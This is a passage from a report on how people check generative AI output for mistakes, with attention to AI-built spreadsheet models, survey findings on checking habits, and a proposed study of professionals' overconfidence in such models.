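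Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI's output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. These figures are self-reported, and nobody observed the checking.

How people check matters as much as how often they check. A quarter of those who answered said they compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. This works for facts, but nobody can look up the right answer to a new financial model. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That would catch an error message or a market share of more than 100%, but probably not a share capital figure that is the answer to the wrong question. Others checked at first but stopped as they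 came to trust the AI. If the AI's mistakes are rare and hard to see, a user can go a long time without noticing one and take that as evidence that checking is unnecessary.

Thorne and Collins fear that AI will weaken the judgement of the person nominally in control of a spreadsheet. People can accept a formula from an AI without ever understanding it, whereas writing one requires at least partial understanding. They cite a 2025 study in which people who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking. The worry is reasonable, but a correlation in self-reported data can't show that AI caused the difference. Thorne and Collins also expect that new tools could help people find errors in AI output.

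### Professionals who accept AI-built models

None of these studies asked professional modellers how sure they were of an AI-built model and then checked whether it was right. Grossman and colleagues did the checking themselves and already had the answers. Poeltl and colleagues measured accuracy without recording anyone's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured both, but for short answers and mostly with non-experts. Kelley and colleagues note that there has been little research on how people check AI output in everyday settings. They mention studies of data analysts and of blind people who use AI in spreadsheets, but both were qualitative descriptions of how people checked.

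We therefore can't calculate a confidence ratio for professionals who use AI, or tell whether it would be higher or lower than for those who build their own models. Professionals might judge AI's work more accurately than their own because they take no pride in it and can look at it afresh, or less accurately because they didn't make the decisions behind it and may not know which are doubtful.

A firm or university could measure the confidence ratio for AI-built models with the MBABench-2.0 tasks, since Poeltl and colleagues have published all of them with solutions. Researchers would give each modeller a finished AI-built workbook and ask for the probability that all its answers are right, after a first look and again after checking and correcting it. They would also record the AI's own estimate. With 100 modellers and a different workbook for each, the ratio would be precise enough to be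 useful.

The two estimates would show the effect of checking. If 59% of the workbooks were right at first and the modellers' average confidence was 70%, the confidence ratio would be 1.2. If checking then raised accuracy to 65% and confidence to 90%, the ratio would rise to 1.4, meaning the modellers had become more overconfident even though the workbooks had improved.
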